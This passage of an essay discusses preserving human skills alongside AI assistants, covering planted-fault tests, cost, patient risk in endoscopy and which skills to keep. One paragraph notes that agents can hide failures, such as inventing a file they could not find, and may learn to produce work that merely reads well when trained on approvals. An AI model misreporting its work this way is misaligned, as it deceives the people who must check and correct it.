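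With two planted faults a week, she sees 26 in a quarter. If she catches 18, her score is 69%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 84%, so a ten-point fall the next quarter could easily be chance. Eight developers with similar skills would see 208 faults, narrowing the uncertainty to about six points either way. The test is therefore better at showing whether the team is losing the skill than whether one person is, and less useful for ranking employees.

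If its score falls for two quarters in a row, the team could shorten the limit for returning faults from four weeks to two and return more faults of the kinds people missed. If the score holds steady, it could try six weeks.

A new colleague would need a different schedule. On her first Tuesday, she might get the refund fault with the agent's list of three likely places to look. After she had solved several faults this way, the agent would suggest only one place, and later none.

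### Objections

#### People will switch it off

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users like systems less when those systems reduce overreliance. Shen and Tamkin found it hard to keep people from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway, and explicit warnings in the second pilot lowered this only to about 25%. Participants complied reliably after Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

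A setting that each user can turn off is therefore unlikely to help people under pressure much. Employers could instead schedule time for the work, as they do for training. Some people might welcome this. In the main experiment, participants with the assistant said they wished they had paid more attention to the library, and some said they felt "lazy". Those without it reported learning more, and both groups enjoyed the tasks. But participants were paid to do one-hour tasks, and people may not enjoy the work under a deadline.

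Recording screens to enforce the rules at work would probably cost more in trust than the practice is worth.

#### Employers pay for speed

How much time people lose when an assistant hands work back depends on whether the skill is new or familiar to them. Anthropic's observational research suggests that AI can cut the time for some familiar tasks by 80%. At that rate, a task that takes an hour with AI would take five hours without it, so an expert who did it unaided for practice would spend four extra hours.

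For people learning the library, the loss was much smaller. The seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes on average, two and a half minutes more than those who delegated everything. If their approach did help them learn, the extra time was well spent. But the experiment used a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to save more time than chat assistants and do more harm to learning, because people spend less effort telling agents what to do.

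An employer can therefore make a reasonable commercial case for leaving learners some of the work, especially when it expects them to stay. Doing the same for experts is harder to justify on output alone, and the economic models of fallback skill show that a firm may sensibly let some of that skill decline. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking. That seems necessary, since a developer whose bonus depends on finished features has good reason not to spend a day on a one-cent error.

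#### Someone may suffer from the practice

When a doctor practises without AI, the patient bears the risk of a missed adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, a doctor who examined 100 patients without AI would find adenomas in about eight fewer of them. The true difference may be smaller, since Pedersen and colleagues note that studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on the benefit.

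It is hard to justify asking patients to accept that risk for the sake of a doctor's skill. The software could instead show nothing while the doctor inspects a section of bowel, then point out anything she missed before she moves on. The patient would get both checks, and the doctor would get the feedback that the Polish doctors apparently lacked. This would take longer, and she might search less carefully if she knew the software would check the same section afterwards.

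Other kinds of work offer easier solutions. An agent can review a developer's code before it reaches a customer, and trainees can practise on old cases with known answers. Sellen and Horvitz point to aviation, where instructors inject faults into simulators so that pilots practise diagnosing problems as well as flying. Simulated cases are better whenever a mistake could seriously hurt someone.

#### Some skills may not be worth keeping

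Few people would now insist that accountants add columns by hand. Shen and Tamkin accept part of this argument. They left questions about writing code out of their quiz because they expect AI coding tools to make remembering a command's exact syntax less important than designing whole systems.

They chose the other questions because people need those skills to supervise AI. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this need is growing. Agents can hide their failures, for instance by inventing a file they could not find, so a person who reads only the agent's report may see nothing wrong. The problem could get worse if developers train agents on users' approvals and tired users approve whatever reads well, because the agents will then learn to produce work that reads well.

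This is a strong argument for having someone check agents, but it doesn't show that the checker has to practise the work. Neither the Trio experiment nor the endoscopy studies tested whether people who can do a task alone catch more of an agent's mistakes. Being able to find faults in code unaided seems likely to help, because checking an agent's code is nearly the same activity, but being able to type out routine functions seems much less likely to. Automated tests or a second agent may also catch some mistakes more cheaply than a person could, although two agents built on similar models may miss the same ones.

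To partly test whether recent practice helps reviewers, a team could plant faults in the work they review and check whether those who had recently done such work alone catch more of them than those who had not. Randomly assigning reviewers to the two groups would make the comparison much more convincing. If practice made no difference to what reviewers caught, the team could drop it and spend the time on reviewing.

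Until someone runs such a test, it makes sense to preserve the skills people would use to find and repair an agent's mistakes, and to let go of those they would use only to produce the same output more slowly. Not everyone in an organisation needs the repair skills, as long as enough people have them and can be reached when something fails. Trainees are harder to plan for, because someone who has only ever supervised an agent may not know what she is failing to check. Experienced developers can give up a skill and still recognise when it is needed.
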